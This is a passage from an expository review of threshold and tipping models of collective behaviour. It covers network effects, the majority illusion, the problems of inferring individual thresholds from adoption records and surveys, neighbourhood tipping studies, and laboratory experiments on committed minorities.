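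In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Marc Wiedermann and his colleagues used Watts's rule to study where a threshold distribution comes from. In their model, everyone who was open to joining did so once more than the same fixed share of their contacts had joined. An outsider who saw only the totals would still infer a broad distribution of thresholds.

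To see how this happens in a simplified version, suppose everyone has ten randomly chosen contacts and joins when more than half of them have joined.

| Share of the whole population acting | Share of people with at least six of their ten contacts acting |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% |

The right-hand column is F. An outsider would conclude that one person has a threshold of 30% and another a threshold of 70%, when both follow the same rule and differ only in whom they know. Wiedermann's team likewise concludes that a person who joins late may be at the edge of the network rather than reluctant.

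Simulations of the full model used random networks of 100,000 people with ten contacts each on average. When 56% of the population was open to acting and people joined once more than 20% of their contacts had, a large cascade occurred as soon as about 5% were certain to act. At the same 56%, no cascade occurred when people joined only after more than half of their contacts had, however many were certain to act. When the whole population was open to acting, a cascade was possible if people required more than half of their contacts to have joined, but not if they required 80%.

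This is a good reply to the objection that people cannot see the total. If a person's contacts are roughly a random sample of the population, Granovetter's equation still works without anyone seeing the whole crowd. But F then no longer describes people's dispositions alone, because it can change when people make new friends, even if nobody becomes more or less willing to act.

It is uncertain how widely this reply applies. The formula that Wiedermann's team derived for F matches the team's simulations well near equilibrium, but less well partway through a cascade when thresholds are intermediate, because active people cluster. The formula also covers only networks in which links form at random, and the team left testing the model on historical cases to later work. Surveys could estimate how many people are open to acting, but the team suggests leaving the share of contacts that people require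 as a free parameter or setting it at an intuitive figure such as 50%. That share determines whether a cascade occurs, so a model that leaves it free can fit many different histories.

### When a rare behaviour looks common

If contacts are not a random sample, the equation itself can fail. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, draw the same network of 14 people twice, with three people active each time. In one drawing, the three active people have many contacts, and at least half of every inactive person's contacts are active. In the other, this is true of no inactive person. If people join when at least half of their contacts have, everyone becomes active in the first case and nothing changes in the second. Three people in 14 are active in both, so no single F can give the right next step for each, because that step depends on which people are active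 as well as how many.

The effect comes from the friendship paradox, the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends have. Someone with 100 contacts appears in 100 people's circles, so if the well-connected are the active ones, their activity looks far more common than it is. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives an example based on the friendships in a karate club of 34 members. If eight well-placed members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends.

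Lerman and her colleagues built networks of 10,000 people in which a few had very many contacts, and made 5% of the people active. In the most uneven networks, 60–80% of people could see that most of their contacts were active. This illusion of a majority grew stronger when people with many contacts were more likely to be active, when contacts were spread more unevenly, and when well-connected people were linked mainly to poorly connected ones. It was much weaker in networks whose links formed at random. In a network of links between political blogs, making 20% of the blogs active could mean that 60–70% of them had mostly active contacts.

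Those figures show what is possible in these networks, because the researchers took the links from real data but assigned the activity themselves. They then swapped activity between people to strengthen its correlation with the number of contacts. They suggest that the illusion may explain sudden shifts in opinion during the Arab Spring and over gay marriage, but they did not test either case.

*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely it is that more than half the people in a very large network see a local majority opposed to the true one. If opinions are distributed at random, that probability goes to zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on how many contacts people have, the probability still goes to zero when links form purely at random, but it can approach one in a network that mimics the uneven number of contacts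 in real ones. The paper cites evidence that real attributes do vary with the number of contacts. For example, people with more contacts tend to vote more liberally and are more likely to vote at all. Whether the illusion affects a given population therefore depends on the correlation between opinions and number of contacts, which researchers can measure.

### Counters, censors and ranked feeds

A public counter, such as a petition's running total of signatures, comes closest to what Granovetter assumed, because everyone sees the same number. When people know that everyone else can see it too, the total becomes common knowledge, which his model leaves out and the people in Chwe's square lacked. But some people will sign only once a certain share of others have, and they can't work out that share from a count of 40,000 signatures unless they know how many people saw the petition. A counter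 also leaves out people who are willing to sign but are waiting for more signatures.

Censorship reduces visible participation. Suppose that 15 people in 100 will protest regardless, and the other 85 will join once they can see ten protesters. If all 15 are visible, everyone protests. If a censor hides half of them, the others see seven or eight and stay at home. An analyst who knew that 15 had protested would wrongly conclude that the other 85 had thresholds above 15%. If the public knew how much the censor was hiding, they could double the number they saw, and the censorship would fail.

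People who are kept apart can sometimes still coordinate. Chwe discusses the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with cells arranged around a central watchtower. Walls keep the prisoners from communicating, but they can all see the tower. If a guard were visibly asleep or overpowered, each prisoner would know that all the others had seen it too. Bentham put blinds on the tower's windows to hide the guard. Joseph Ragen, who ran an Illinois prison with a tower of this kind from 1936 to 1961, told visitors that every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned, and he also posted guards elsewhere. By the same logic, deleting a single post keeps readers unaware, but when a whole network is shut down, every user learns at the same moment that something is wrong.

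Granovetter used friendship weights to give each person a different influence on each other person. In his terms, a ranked feed, where software chooses the posts each user sees, changes those weights every time it reorders posts. If the feed favours accounts with many followers, the majority-illusion results suggest that it should magnify whatever those accounts are doing, including their silence, so a majority view that they avoid could look rare. This is an inference from research on fixed networks, and the size of the effect would depend on the ranking. Because feeds also differ between users, a million people may see the same post without any of them knowing that the others have. A personalised feed can therefore raise each person's estimate of support without creating common knowledge.

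### Refutation or missing measurements

Partial visibility refutes the version of the theory in which the number of people acting now determines the number acting next. The two 14-person networks are a counterexample, and so are the square and the kite. These examples don't refute the claim that people act when they believe enough others are acting, because every model in this section assumes it.

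Repairing the theory requires many more measurements. A crowd of 100 has 100 thresholds but 9,900 possible influences of one person on another. A theorist who can assume any influences can explain almost any outcome, as can one who can redraw F. A few summary statistics may be enough instead of all these measurements. Lerman and her colleagues reproduced most of their simulated results with a formula based on people's numbers of contacts, how people with different numbers link up, and which people are active. But they also found that networks with the same spread of contacts and the same overall tendency for similar people to link can have different amounts of illusion, so the coarsest summaries are not enough. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* gives a similar caution from physics and epidemiology, where the structure of a network can produce cascades or make an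 expected threshold disappear.

Contacts leave records in follower lists, call logs and membership rolls, so researchers can measure a network before an episode begins and keep it fixed while they test the forecast. Thresholds leave no record until people act. But a list of contacts shows only roughly whom people pay attention to, and when a person acts would still be an unreliable guide to their threshold. In Chwe's simulation of 30 people, each hearing from two others picked at random, those who acted early mostly had low thresholds, but those who acted late did not necessarily have high ones.

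## Inferring thresholds from records of who acted when

Clinic records, membership rolls and time-stamped posts show when people acted, and researchers usually infer thresholds from them by counting earlier adopters. If eleven women in a village adopted family planning before a twelfth did, researchers assign the twelfth a threshold of 11. Granovetter proposed this method for villages. Network studies count only the person's own contacts who had already acted when she did, a number called her exposure at adoption.

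Thresholds inferred from the order in which people acted always reproduce that order, even if each woman went to the clinic for her own reasons, just as people in a shower open umbrellas because of the rain and not because others do. Granovetter calls the procedure "tautological" and expects it to explain little.

He still thought researchers could use the inferred thresholds. They could relate them to a woman's background, attitudes and social position, and use that relationship to predict the threshold distribution in villages that the innovation had not yet reached. Those predictions could be wrong, so checking them would be a real test.

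### Dozier's Korean villages

David Dozier ran this test in a 1977 dissertation, which Granovetter summarises. His data gave the month in which each woman in 23 rural Korean villages first adopted family planning, if she did, between 1964 and 1973. Using 18 of the villages, he fitted regressions that related a woman's threshold to her other characteristics. He applied these to the women in the other five villages and ran Granovetter's equation forward to predict where adoption would stop. He then compared these predictions, and those of ordinary regressions that ignored thresholds, with actual adoption in the five villages.

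The threshold model did worse than the ordinary regressions when the equations explained less than half of the variance in thresholds. Above half, it did far better, and many of its predictions approached 100% accuracy.

Granovetter warns that some of the predictors could not have been measured before the period began, and that they correlate so closely with thresholds that they have no real explanatory power. As an invented example, suppose an interviewer in 1973 asks each woman how many of her friends approve of contraception. A late adopter lives among women who have used it for years, so her answer partly reflects how late she adopted. It would predict her threshold very well, but a forecaster in 1964 would not have had it. Such predictors raise the share of variance explained, so the forecasts that beat ordinary regression may be the ones that depend most on them.

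A weak regression can be especially harmful to a threshold forecast, because its predictions are less spread out than the real thresholds and the outcome depends on that spread. Suppose a village of 100 people has normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation is above the critical value of 12.2 in Granovetter's model, so nearly everyone adopts. If a regression explains half the variance, the thresholds it predicts have a standard deviation of only 10.6, and the forecast is about one adopter. A forecaster can add random scatter to restore the missing spread, but has to guess the shape of its distribution.

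Dozier tested his forecasts on only five villages, and all 23 villages in the study went through the same decade in the same country. His design is still good, because he had not used those five villages to fit the equations, and he compared his forecasts with ones that left out influence.

### The opacity problem

Even a perfect record of who acted when may not reveal people's thresholds. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2018), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, give the example of three people, here called Ida, Jon and Kay, who are all linked to one another. Ida has a threshold of 0, and Jon and Kay each have a threshold of 1. Ida acts first. If Jon checks on his friends next, he sees one active contact and joins. Kay then checks, sees two and joins. Exposure at adoption is therefore 0, 1 and 2, although the true thresholds are 0, 1 and 1. If Kay checks before Jon, his exposure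 overstates his threshold instead.

Kay was ready to act as soon as Ida had, but she wasn't looking. The record would have been the same if Kay's threshold had been 2, or if all three had thresholds of 0 and acted at different times.

Berry and colleagues examined every connected network of two to four people, with every set of thresholds that leads everyone to act eventually. In 86 of the 115 cases, at least one person's threshold always remained uncertain. They also simulated networks of 1,000 people with an average of 12 to 20 contacts and thresholds averaging about five. Estimating each person's threshold as the number of their contacts who had already acted when they did gave a typical error of 3.1 to 8.1 contacts, compared with an unavoidable error of 1.

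Another of their simulations is more worrying. Everyone except the 5% who started the process had the same threshold, 20% of their contacts. Yet exposure at adoption was spread roughly evenly across the whole range, and about a tenth of people appeared to need all of their contacts to act first. An analyst who treated these exposures as thresholds would have wrongly concluded that thresholds varied widely.

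Their proposed correction also uses occasions when someone checked but did not act. Suppose Jon and Kay had both checked before Ida acted.

| Step | Who looks | Active contacts | Acts? | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jon | 0 | No | Jon's threshold is above 0 |
| 2 | Kay | 0 | No | Kay's threshold is above 0 |
| 3 | Ida | 0 | Yes | Ida's threshold is 0 |
| 4 | Jon | 1 | Yes | Jon's threshold is exactly 1 |
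| 5 | Kay | 2 | Yes | Kay's threshold is 1 or 2 |

The analyst fits a regression to people like Jon, whose exact thresholds are known from the record, and uses it to estimate the thresholds of people like Kay. In the simulations, this cut the error from 3.1–8.1 to about 1.15–1.35, even though fewer than 15% of thresholds were known exactly. When people had an average of 20 contacts, only 13 of 983 were. But the simulated people had a known characteristic that accounted for about 90% of the variance in their thresholds. Few real predictors are that good, and the correction would help less with weaker ones.

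### Fifty hashtags

Berry and colleagues then studied 50 hashtags used by 3.2 million Twitter users. They linked users who had mentioned each other and assumed that people checked on their contacts whenever they tweeted. Among users with at least one active contact, 21% of adoptions had an uncertain threshold. The threshold could be determined from the record 91% of the time when one contact had already used the hashtag, and 66% of the time when two had.

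For each hashtag, they asked whether people were more likely to adopt it after two contacts had used it than after one. An increase would suggest that adopters need reinforcement from several people. They calculated this twice, once with the highest threshold that each user's record allowed, which is the usual method, and once with the lowest. The usual method showed an increase for nearly all 50 hashtags. The lowest thresholds showed a decrease instead for 19 of them, including #ferguson, #hurricanesandy and #kony2012. Both calculations showed an increase for the other 31, including #marriageequality and #bringbackourgirls.

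The two calculations are extremes, so the evidence on those 19 hashtags is inconclusive. The calculations disagreed more often for hashtags that spread in a short burst. Thresholds were also measured less precisely when adopters were closely linked with one another. With two active contacts, the record was enough to determine 46% of thresholds for the most tightly clustered hashtags and 74% for the least. This is a problem because behaviour that needs reinforcement spreads best in tightly clustered networks.

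Berry and colleagues assume that people adopt because their contacts influence them. An analyst can use their correction to infer that Kay's threshold was 1 or 2 if she was responding to her friends, but not to determine whether she was responding to them.

### Friends who are alike, and friends in the same place

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine a parent asking Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him. He might also say yes because he and Joey became friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills would lead them both to jump. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example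 is the cause.

Homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves, can make people convincingly appear to have thresholds when they don't. Suppose half the people in a town are keen on a cause and half are indifferent. Everyone has ten friends, eight of their own kind and two of the other. Over a month, each keen person acts on a day that happens to suit her, no indifferent person acts, and nobody is influenced by anyone else.

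A keen person and her eight keen friends act in random order, so the number of friends who have acted before her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. An analyst would therefore infer thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 80% of a person's friends. By the end of the month, everyone with eight active friends has acted and no one with two has, which looks like very strong influence.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that the problem is general. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his hidden traits. Because he and Ian are friends, Joey's traits are evidence of Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps predict Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove this connection, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

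Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring either the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive friendship. Sinan Aral and colleagues matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, then compared those whose contacts had adopted an online service with those whose contacts had not. Shalizi and Thomas object that a trait missing from the 46 could still explain part of the difference. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) likewise argues that ordinary network data are unlikely to include enough traits, and adds that friends share surroundings. A new fast-food restaurant, for instance, might make several of them gain weight at about the same time.

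Shalizi and Thomas describe a cleverer approach by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis, who look for a third person who resembles the subject as much as the friend does but could not have influenced the subject. Any apparent influence from that person measures the effect of similarity, and any additional effect from the friend is presumably real influence.

Researchers who compare whole groups face a related difficulty, which Manski (1993) named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. They are trying to infer from behaviour alone whether a group's average behaviour affects its members, but the members' behaviour makes up that average. Suppose that 60% of workers strike at one factory and 20% at another. Perhaps 60% and 20% would have struck whatever their colleagues did. Or perhaps only 30% and 10% would have, and each percentage point of turnout adds another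 half a point, since 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 and 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The turnout figures fit both accounts. But if a pay cut made another 10% of the second factory's workers willing to strike whatever their colleagues did, turnout there would rise to 30% on the first account and 40% on the second.

Manski found that the inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group. Even then, its prospects depend on how the characteristics that define the groups relate to those that directly affect behaviour. Shalizi and Thomas show that when friends share hidden traits, even a map of who knows whom isn't enough.

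Some researchers estimate thresholds without data on timing. Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, looked at friendships and smoking among 1,221 American high-school students at a single point in time. They searched for the threshold that mispredicted the fewest students' smoking from their friends' smoking. Their best estimate was that a student smokes if at least 55% of friends do, which did not fit 438 students, or 36%. Setting the threshold at two friends instead of a percentage failed to fit 40%. This approach uses data on non-smokers as well as smokers, but Jackson and Storms assume peer influence for the sake of illustration and acknowledge that homophily could confound the estimate, since students who smoke may choose friends who smoke.

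### Spain's 2011 protests

The best-known attempt to infer thresholds from a protest runs into most of these difficulties. On 15 May 2011, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in 59 Spanish cities over the political response to the financial crisis, and hundreds then camped in city squares. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) tracked 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 protest messages from 25 April to 25 May. They treated a user's first protest message as the moment of joining, and approximated the user's threshold as the share of accounts the user followed in the network that had already joined.

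These thresholds were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, with peaks at 0 and 0.5. The researchers interpret the peak at 0 as the people who started the recruitment and the peak at 0.5 as people who joined once half of their contacts had. Users who joined before 15 May had lower thresholds on average. Most users joined after a sudden burst of joining among the accounts they followed, though the earliest users did not.

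However, the data would also show an even spread if nobody had influenced anybody. The researchers built the network from people who had posted about the protests, and only about 2% of its users stayed silent, so nearly everyone a user followed joined in the end. If they had all joined in random order, each user would have been equally likely to come anywhere among her contacts, like the keen people in the invented town, and the measured thresholds would have been spread evenly from 0 to 1. The simulation by Berry and colleagues in which everyone had a threshold of 20% also gave a roughly even spread. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the Spanish distribution whether users had a wide range of thresholds, a single threshold or none.

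The peaks at 0 and one half are a little harder to explain away. Any user can have a share of 0, and any user with an even number of contacts can have a share of exactly one half, so some bunching at those values is inevitable. But any user can also have a share of 1, so there should be a peak there too, and the researchers don't report one. Some users at 0 may really have been instigators, or they may have heard about the protests elsewhere.

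Early joiners have lower thresholds largely because of how thresholds are measured. Only about 10% of users had joined by 15 May, so few people who joined before then could have had many active contacts.

Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated influence because they did not control for homophily or exposure to offline media. They point to earlier studies in which networks still predicted recruitment after controlling for demographics. They also treat the lack of media coverage before 15 May as a natural experiment. They reason that if news coverage had drawn in people whose contacts were inactive, more users should have had thresholds near 0 once coverage began, and this did not happen.

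That test is weak because it can mistake outside influence for influence from contacts. A user who joined on 18 May only because of a television report would by then have followed many accounts that had already joined. She would appear in the data with a high threshold, although none of her contacts had any effect on her. The evidence from the bursts has the same problem. When a large demonstration moves many people within a few days, almost all of them will have contacts who joined just before they did.

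The data are also incomplete: the researchers estimate that they captured somewhat more than a third of the protest messages on Twitter. If a contact's first message is missing, that contact seems to join later, which lowers other people's measured thresholds. Opacity raises them, so the net error could go either way.

Their findings about timing and position in the network are more reliable because they don't assume that exposure equals a threshold. Early participants were scattered throughout the network, while people whose messages set off the longest chains tended to be near its centre. The researchers say the study "sheds no light that helps predict when it will happen again".

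### Neighbourhoods that tip

Schelling's account of segregation allows a different kind of test. If white residents leave once the minority share passes some level, a researcher can look for that level in census figures without estimating any individual's threshold. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, did this for American cities from 1970 to 2000. Leaving out their control variables, they modelled a neighbourhood's change in white population over ten years as

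change = p(m − m\*) + d · [1 if m > m\*, otherwise 0],

where m is the minority share at the start of the decade, m\* is the city's tipping point and p is a smooth curve. The number d measures the sudden change at the tipping point. Many things could make white residents leave as the minority share rises, including poverty or declining housing. To produce a large d, though, they would have to worsen abruptly at that particular share.

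The researchers had to find m\* in the same data, and anyone who searches noisy data for a break is likely to find one. For Chicago in the 1970s, they therefore searched in two-thirds of the neighbourhoods and checked the result in the other third. They found the break at a minority share of 5.7%. In the third they had held back, the white population grew in neighbourhoods just below that share and fell substantially in those just above it.

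They found similar though less extreme patterns in most cities, with tipping points ranging from 5% to 20%. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes. A city's tipping points in different decades were highly correlated, so an estimate from one decade helps predict the next. Rents and house prices showed no comparable break. In their 2007 working paper, Card, Mas and Rothstein report that the breaks were as strong in the suburbs as near areas with many minority residents, which they believe rules out the main alternative explanations. An earlier draft, *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation in Neighborhoods and Schools*, found that the patterns were very pronounced in the 1970s and 1980s and weaker in the 1990s.

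Card and colleagues define the tipping point as the minority share at which a stable mixed neighbourhood stops being possible. Similarly, the small riot in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd stops being stable when the standard deviation of thresholds passes 12.2. In Kuran's model, the tipping point is instead an unstable level from which participation can rise or fall. Card and colleagues prefer their definition because it explains why many neighbourhoods sit just below the tipping point.

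Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census data and concluded that Schelling's model "largely fails the tests". The model predicts that a neighbourhood whiter than its tipping point will stay white or become whiter, and that one below it will lose its white residents. Easterly instead found more white flight from neighbourhoods that began with a high white share than from mixed ones. The white share did fall by at least 50 percentage points in 3,965 of 41,321 urban neighbourhoods between 1970 and 2000, but the pattern of change across all neighbourhoods did not match the model's prediction.

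The two studies test different things. Easterly points out that a break at one minority share is necessary for the tipping model but not sufficient, because the model also predicts where neighbourhoods go afterwards. His own method could miss real breaks, since he fits a smooth curve to neighbourhoods from many cities, which will blur the breaks if cities tip at different points. He does let the tipping point vary with neighbourhood characteristics, though not freely from city to city as Card and colleagues do. Together, the results are good evidence that white residents' moves changed sharply at a particular minority share in many cities, but much weaker evidence that neighbourhoods past that share went on to lose nearly all their white residents.

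The thresholds behind these moves may also have shifted. Easterly cites Gallup surveys in which the share of white Americans who said they would move if black people came to their neighbourhood in "great numbers" fell from 73% in 1966 to 25% in 1997. Even if only part of that fall reflects a real change in attitudes, a tipping point estimated from 1970s data could be inaccurate for the 1990s.

### Recent work on prediction

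Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, observe that researchers have typically proposed a mechanism first and then fitted it to field data. They call building data into the design and validation of models a crucial challenge.

Simulation studies have become more careful about what counts as a cascade. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), which simulates the spread of digital technology among firms, counts a run as a cascade only if at least half the firms adopt, adoption goes from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and it rises by at least two percentage points in at least one period. These conditions exclude slow accumulation by firms acting independently. In real records, they would not exclude adoption caused by a common shock, which can easily be that fast.

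Other researchers obtain thresholds from people's choices instead of adoption records. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, elicit them directly. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) uses people's choices to estimate how much they value a product's features and how much they value knowing that others have adopted it. A person's threshold is then the lowest level of adoption by others at which she would prefer having the product to going without it. If her estimated threshold is 0 or less, she would adopt the product regardless of what others do, and if it is 1 or more, she never would.

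According to that study, earlier work showed that the method recovers known thresholds from simulated data and predicts individuals' choices in tasks not used for the estimates. These predictions are of single choices, not of where adoption in a village will stop. The method also avoids several of the problems with records, because each person is shown a level of adoption regardless of who her friends are or when she last checked on them. A forecaster who relies on such thresholds has to assume that people will act in a crowd as they did in the task.

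## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and tipping

Records of who acted when show each person's choice only at the level of participation they happened to face. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate individual thresholds by asking each person what they would do at every level. They can also repeat the same situation with new groups to see how reliably groups tip.

### Asking about every level

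In the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, experimenters ask each person what they would do at every possible level of others' participation. The answers form the kind of demand schedule that Granovetter compared to thresholds.

Lazzaro and colleagues used the method with 399 people they recruited online. Their "products" were gambles. A participant could keep a safe 100 points or adopt the product, which meant drawing a ball from an urn of 40. A blue ball was worth 300 points and an orange ball was worth nothing. For each product, participants said whether they would adopt it if none of four other participants did, if one did, and so on up to four. Someone who would adopt only if at least two others did has a threshold of two.

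The researchers later grouped each participant with four others, counted how many of the four had adopted, and paid the participant according to the answer they had given for that number. Participants could neither know nor influence the number in advance, so any of their five answers might determine their pay, and a false answer could only lower it.

The seven products differed in the share of balls with visible colours that were blue (90% in attractive products, 50% in unattractive ones) and in the share of balls whose colour was hidden (none, a quarter, half or all). Participants knew that others might have seen different information about a product, so they had some reason to treat other people's choices as evidence.

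Of the response patterns, 92.9% fitted a single threshold, meaning the answer never went from yes back to no as the number of adopters rose. Only 6 of the 32 possible patterns of five answers fit a threshold, so random answers would fit about 19% of the time. The result is still weaker support for threshold models than it looks, because a person who says yes to all five questions, or no to all five, fits the pattern without being influenced by anyone. The screen also listed the five levels in increasing order, and Lazzaro's team concedes that the method may encourage tidy answers. One analysis included only people whose answers fitted a threshold for every product, which left 326 of the 399.

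The share of participants open to influence depended on the product. For the attractive gamble with every ball visible, only 14.0% gave an answer that changed with the number of adopters. When half the balls were hidden, 57.6% of the same participants did. Most thresholds were therefore at the extremes for the first gamble but not for the second. By Granovetter's standard, the first result refutes the model and the second does not.

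These distributions also differed from Granovetter's bell curve. Many participants would always adopt, many would never adopt, and the rest were spread between these extremes.

### Whether thresholds are fixed

Among people who were willing to adopt at some level, the average threshold moved a long way from one product to another.

| Product | Average threshold, out of four peers |
|---|---|
| 90% blue, all balls visible | 0.30 |
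| 50% blue, all balls visible | 1.83 |
| 90% of visible balls blue, half the balls hidden | 1.59 |

People had an obvious reason to look to others when half the balls were hidden. The rise to 1.83 is more surprising, because with every ball visible, other people's choices give no information about the odds, and the gamble is worth 150 points on average against a safe 100. People still waited for nearly two others. Lazzaro's team suggests that they may have been close to indifferent, so that any signal could sway them, or unsure how much they would like the gamble, or inclined to conform.

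Hiding half the balls made people about 4 percentage points more likely to adopt at some level of participation, but it also raised the number of peers they required by about one. An uncertain product therefore has slightly more potential adopters, but a cascade among them is harder to start.

Each person answered about all seven products in one sitting, so a threshold isn't a fixed trait. This supports Granovetter's view that a person may have a different threshold for every riot, and it counts against measuring thresholds once and reusing them in new circumstances. The usual equation doesn't help with this problem. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) explain in *Modelling social norms* that it keeps the threshold distribution constant over time, even though a threshold may depend on perceived costs and benefits.

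Yet some people consistently had higher thresholds than others. The product conditions, together with measured traits such as risk aversion and optimism about the hidden balls, explained 34.9% of the variance in thresholds. Allowing each person a constant tendency towards high or low thresholds raised this to 60.3%. The remaining 40% reflects a mix of random error and individual reactions to particular products, which can't be separated because the researchers asked about each product only once. This unexplained variance left the fuller model with a typical error of almost one peer out of four.

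So a forecaster who knows a person's threshold in one situation can say something about whether she will act early or late in the next, but little about the level at which she will act. Even her tendency to act early or late may not last. The study's participants answered seven similar sets of questions in a row, so their consistency may reflect a style of answering, and they were not asked again months later.

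Judging from the published coefficients, the measured traits account for only about 2 of the 34.9 percentage points, and product conditions account for the rest. A forecast of one product's spread could not use the differences between products, and the traits would explain only about 3% of the differences between people. David Dozier's forecasts for Korean villages beat ordinary regressions only when his equations explained more than half of the variance in thresholds. He studied contraception rather than gambles and had more specific information about the women, but the gap between 3% and more than half is wide.

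Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, asked more than 5,000 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans when they would support affirmative action, using payments designed to reward honest answers. Most made their support conditional on how many others supported it. Their thresholds depended on how much they thought they would benefit and how much pressure they felt to conform, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

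After the federal government changed its support for affirmative action, people's thresholds shifted, but their perceived benefits and beliefs did not. Kuran's model allows for this. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other events in between caused the shift. But if the finding is right, polls that tracked only beliefs would have missed the change in what people were willing to do.

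Janas and colleagues measure thresholds by asking people at what point they would switch. This is simpler than asking about every level, but it assumes that each person has a single switching point, so it could not have detected people like the minority in Lazzaro's experiment whose answers went from yes back to no.

### Thresholds worked out from choices

A third method, the one behind *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, infers thresholds from choices among products. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, showed people sets of products and had them pick one or none. Each product came with a list of features, including the share of other people who had already adopted it. The threshold is then

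τ = R / γ,

where R is the person's resistance, the amount by which she prefers her present situation to the product when nobody else has adopted it, and γ is the extra value she would get if everyone else had. Suppose she prefers her present messaging app to a new one by 3 points, and having all her friends on the new one would be worth 5. Her threshold is 3/5, or 60% of her friends.

The researchers ran the experiment with 300 people choosing messaging apps and 296 choosing policies on carbon capture. They checked whether each person's estimated threshold for each app or policy lay strictly between 0 and 1, meaning that other people's choices could affect that person's. It did in 61% of the cases involving apps and 20% of those involving policies. For the policy they show as an example, most people were either in favour or against, whatever their peers thought.

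The difference makes sense, because a messaging app is useless if none of one's friends have it. The figure for policies is harder to reconcile with the finding that most Americans make their support for affirmative action conditional on others' support. Carbon capture may create less social pressure than affirmative action does. Or the methods may explain the gap, because asking people directly what they would do if more people agreed draws their attention to others, whereas the choice task listed others' support as one of six features. No study has used both methods with the same people on the same issue, so the share of a public that is open to influence on a political question remains very uncertain.

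To test the estimates, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the rest. The estimated thresholds did significantly better than thresholds drawn at random, but this is a weak test because random thresholds ignore a person's tastes as well as her response to others. A model of tastes alone might have done nearly as well, since the improvement had a similar effect size in both experiments (0.535 for policies and 0.494 for apps), even though influence could have mattered in only a fifth of the policy cases.

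The choices were also hypothetical, and Tanase and colleagues call their threshold estimates "to some extent model-dependent", though the results held up under most of the alternative statistical assumptions they tried. Their model assumes that each additional 10% of friends adds the same value, which would be wrong for someone who cares only about being in the majority. They also assume that a product spreads much faster than people's thresholds change.

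Neither research team has yet checked whether its thresholds predict what a real group does. Lazzaro's team instead simulated how products would spread if people acted on the participants' answers. The researchers arranged 399 simulated people in a ring, linked each to four neighbours, drew their thresholds from those answers, and started with two linked adopters. Products spread when 90% of their visible balls were blue, and they spread further when some links reached across the ring. Products with 50% blue balls, and the one with every ball hidden, hardly spread beyond the first two people. When the researchers drew thresholds only from less risk-averse participants, the links across the ring increased the spread more.

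### Committed minorities

Group experiments directly test the collective part of the theory. The best known experiment concerns conventions, such as whether to greet people with a handshake or a bow. Ye and Zino distinguish conventions from norms. With a convention, people gain by doing the same as others, and the alternatives are about equally good. With a norm, people often punish those who deviate.

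In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people play a naming game online. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed them a picture, and paid them if they gave it the same name. Every group soon settled on one name. The confederates that the researchers had placed in each group then began using a different name and never gave it up. The researchers varied the share of confederates between groups and assigned participants to groups at random.

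In the ten groups, confederates failed to change the convention when they made up less than about 25% of the group, and succeeded when they reached that share. In one case, one additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. Because the experimenters introduced the confederates and chose how many there were, neither homophily nor a common shock can explain the result. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of a tipping point than any of the adoption records. The 25% figure is approximate because one person made up 3 to 5% of a group.

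A quarter of the group can be enough to change the name, even though a participant who wants to match her partner should switch only if she expects more than half of her partners to use the new one. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. It assumes a very large group in which each ordinary member uses whichever name most of her last 11 partners used. If 20% of the group are confederates, about 1% of the ordinary members will by chance have met six or more of them in their last 11 rounds. Those members switch, which leads a few others to switch, but the new name levels off at about 21% of the group. If 25% are confederates, about 3% of the ordinary members switch at first, and their switching leads others to switch until nearly everyone uses the new name.

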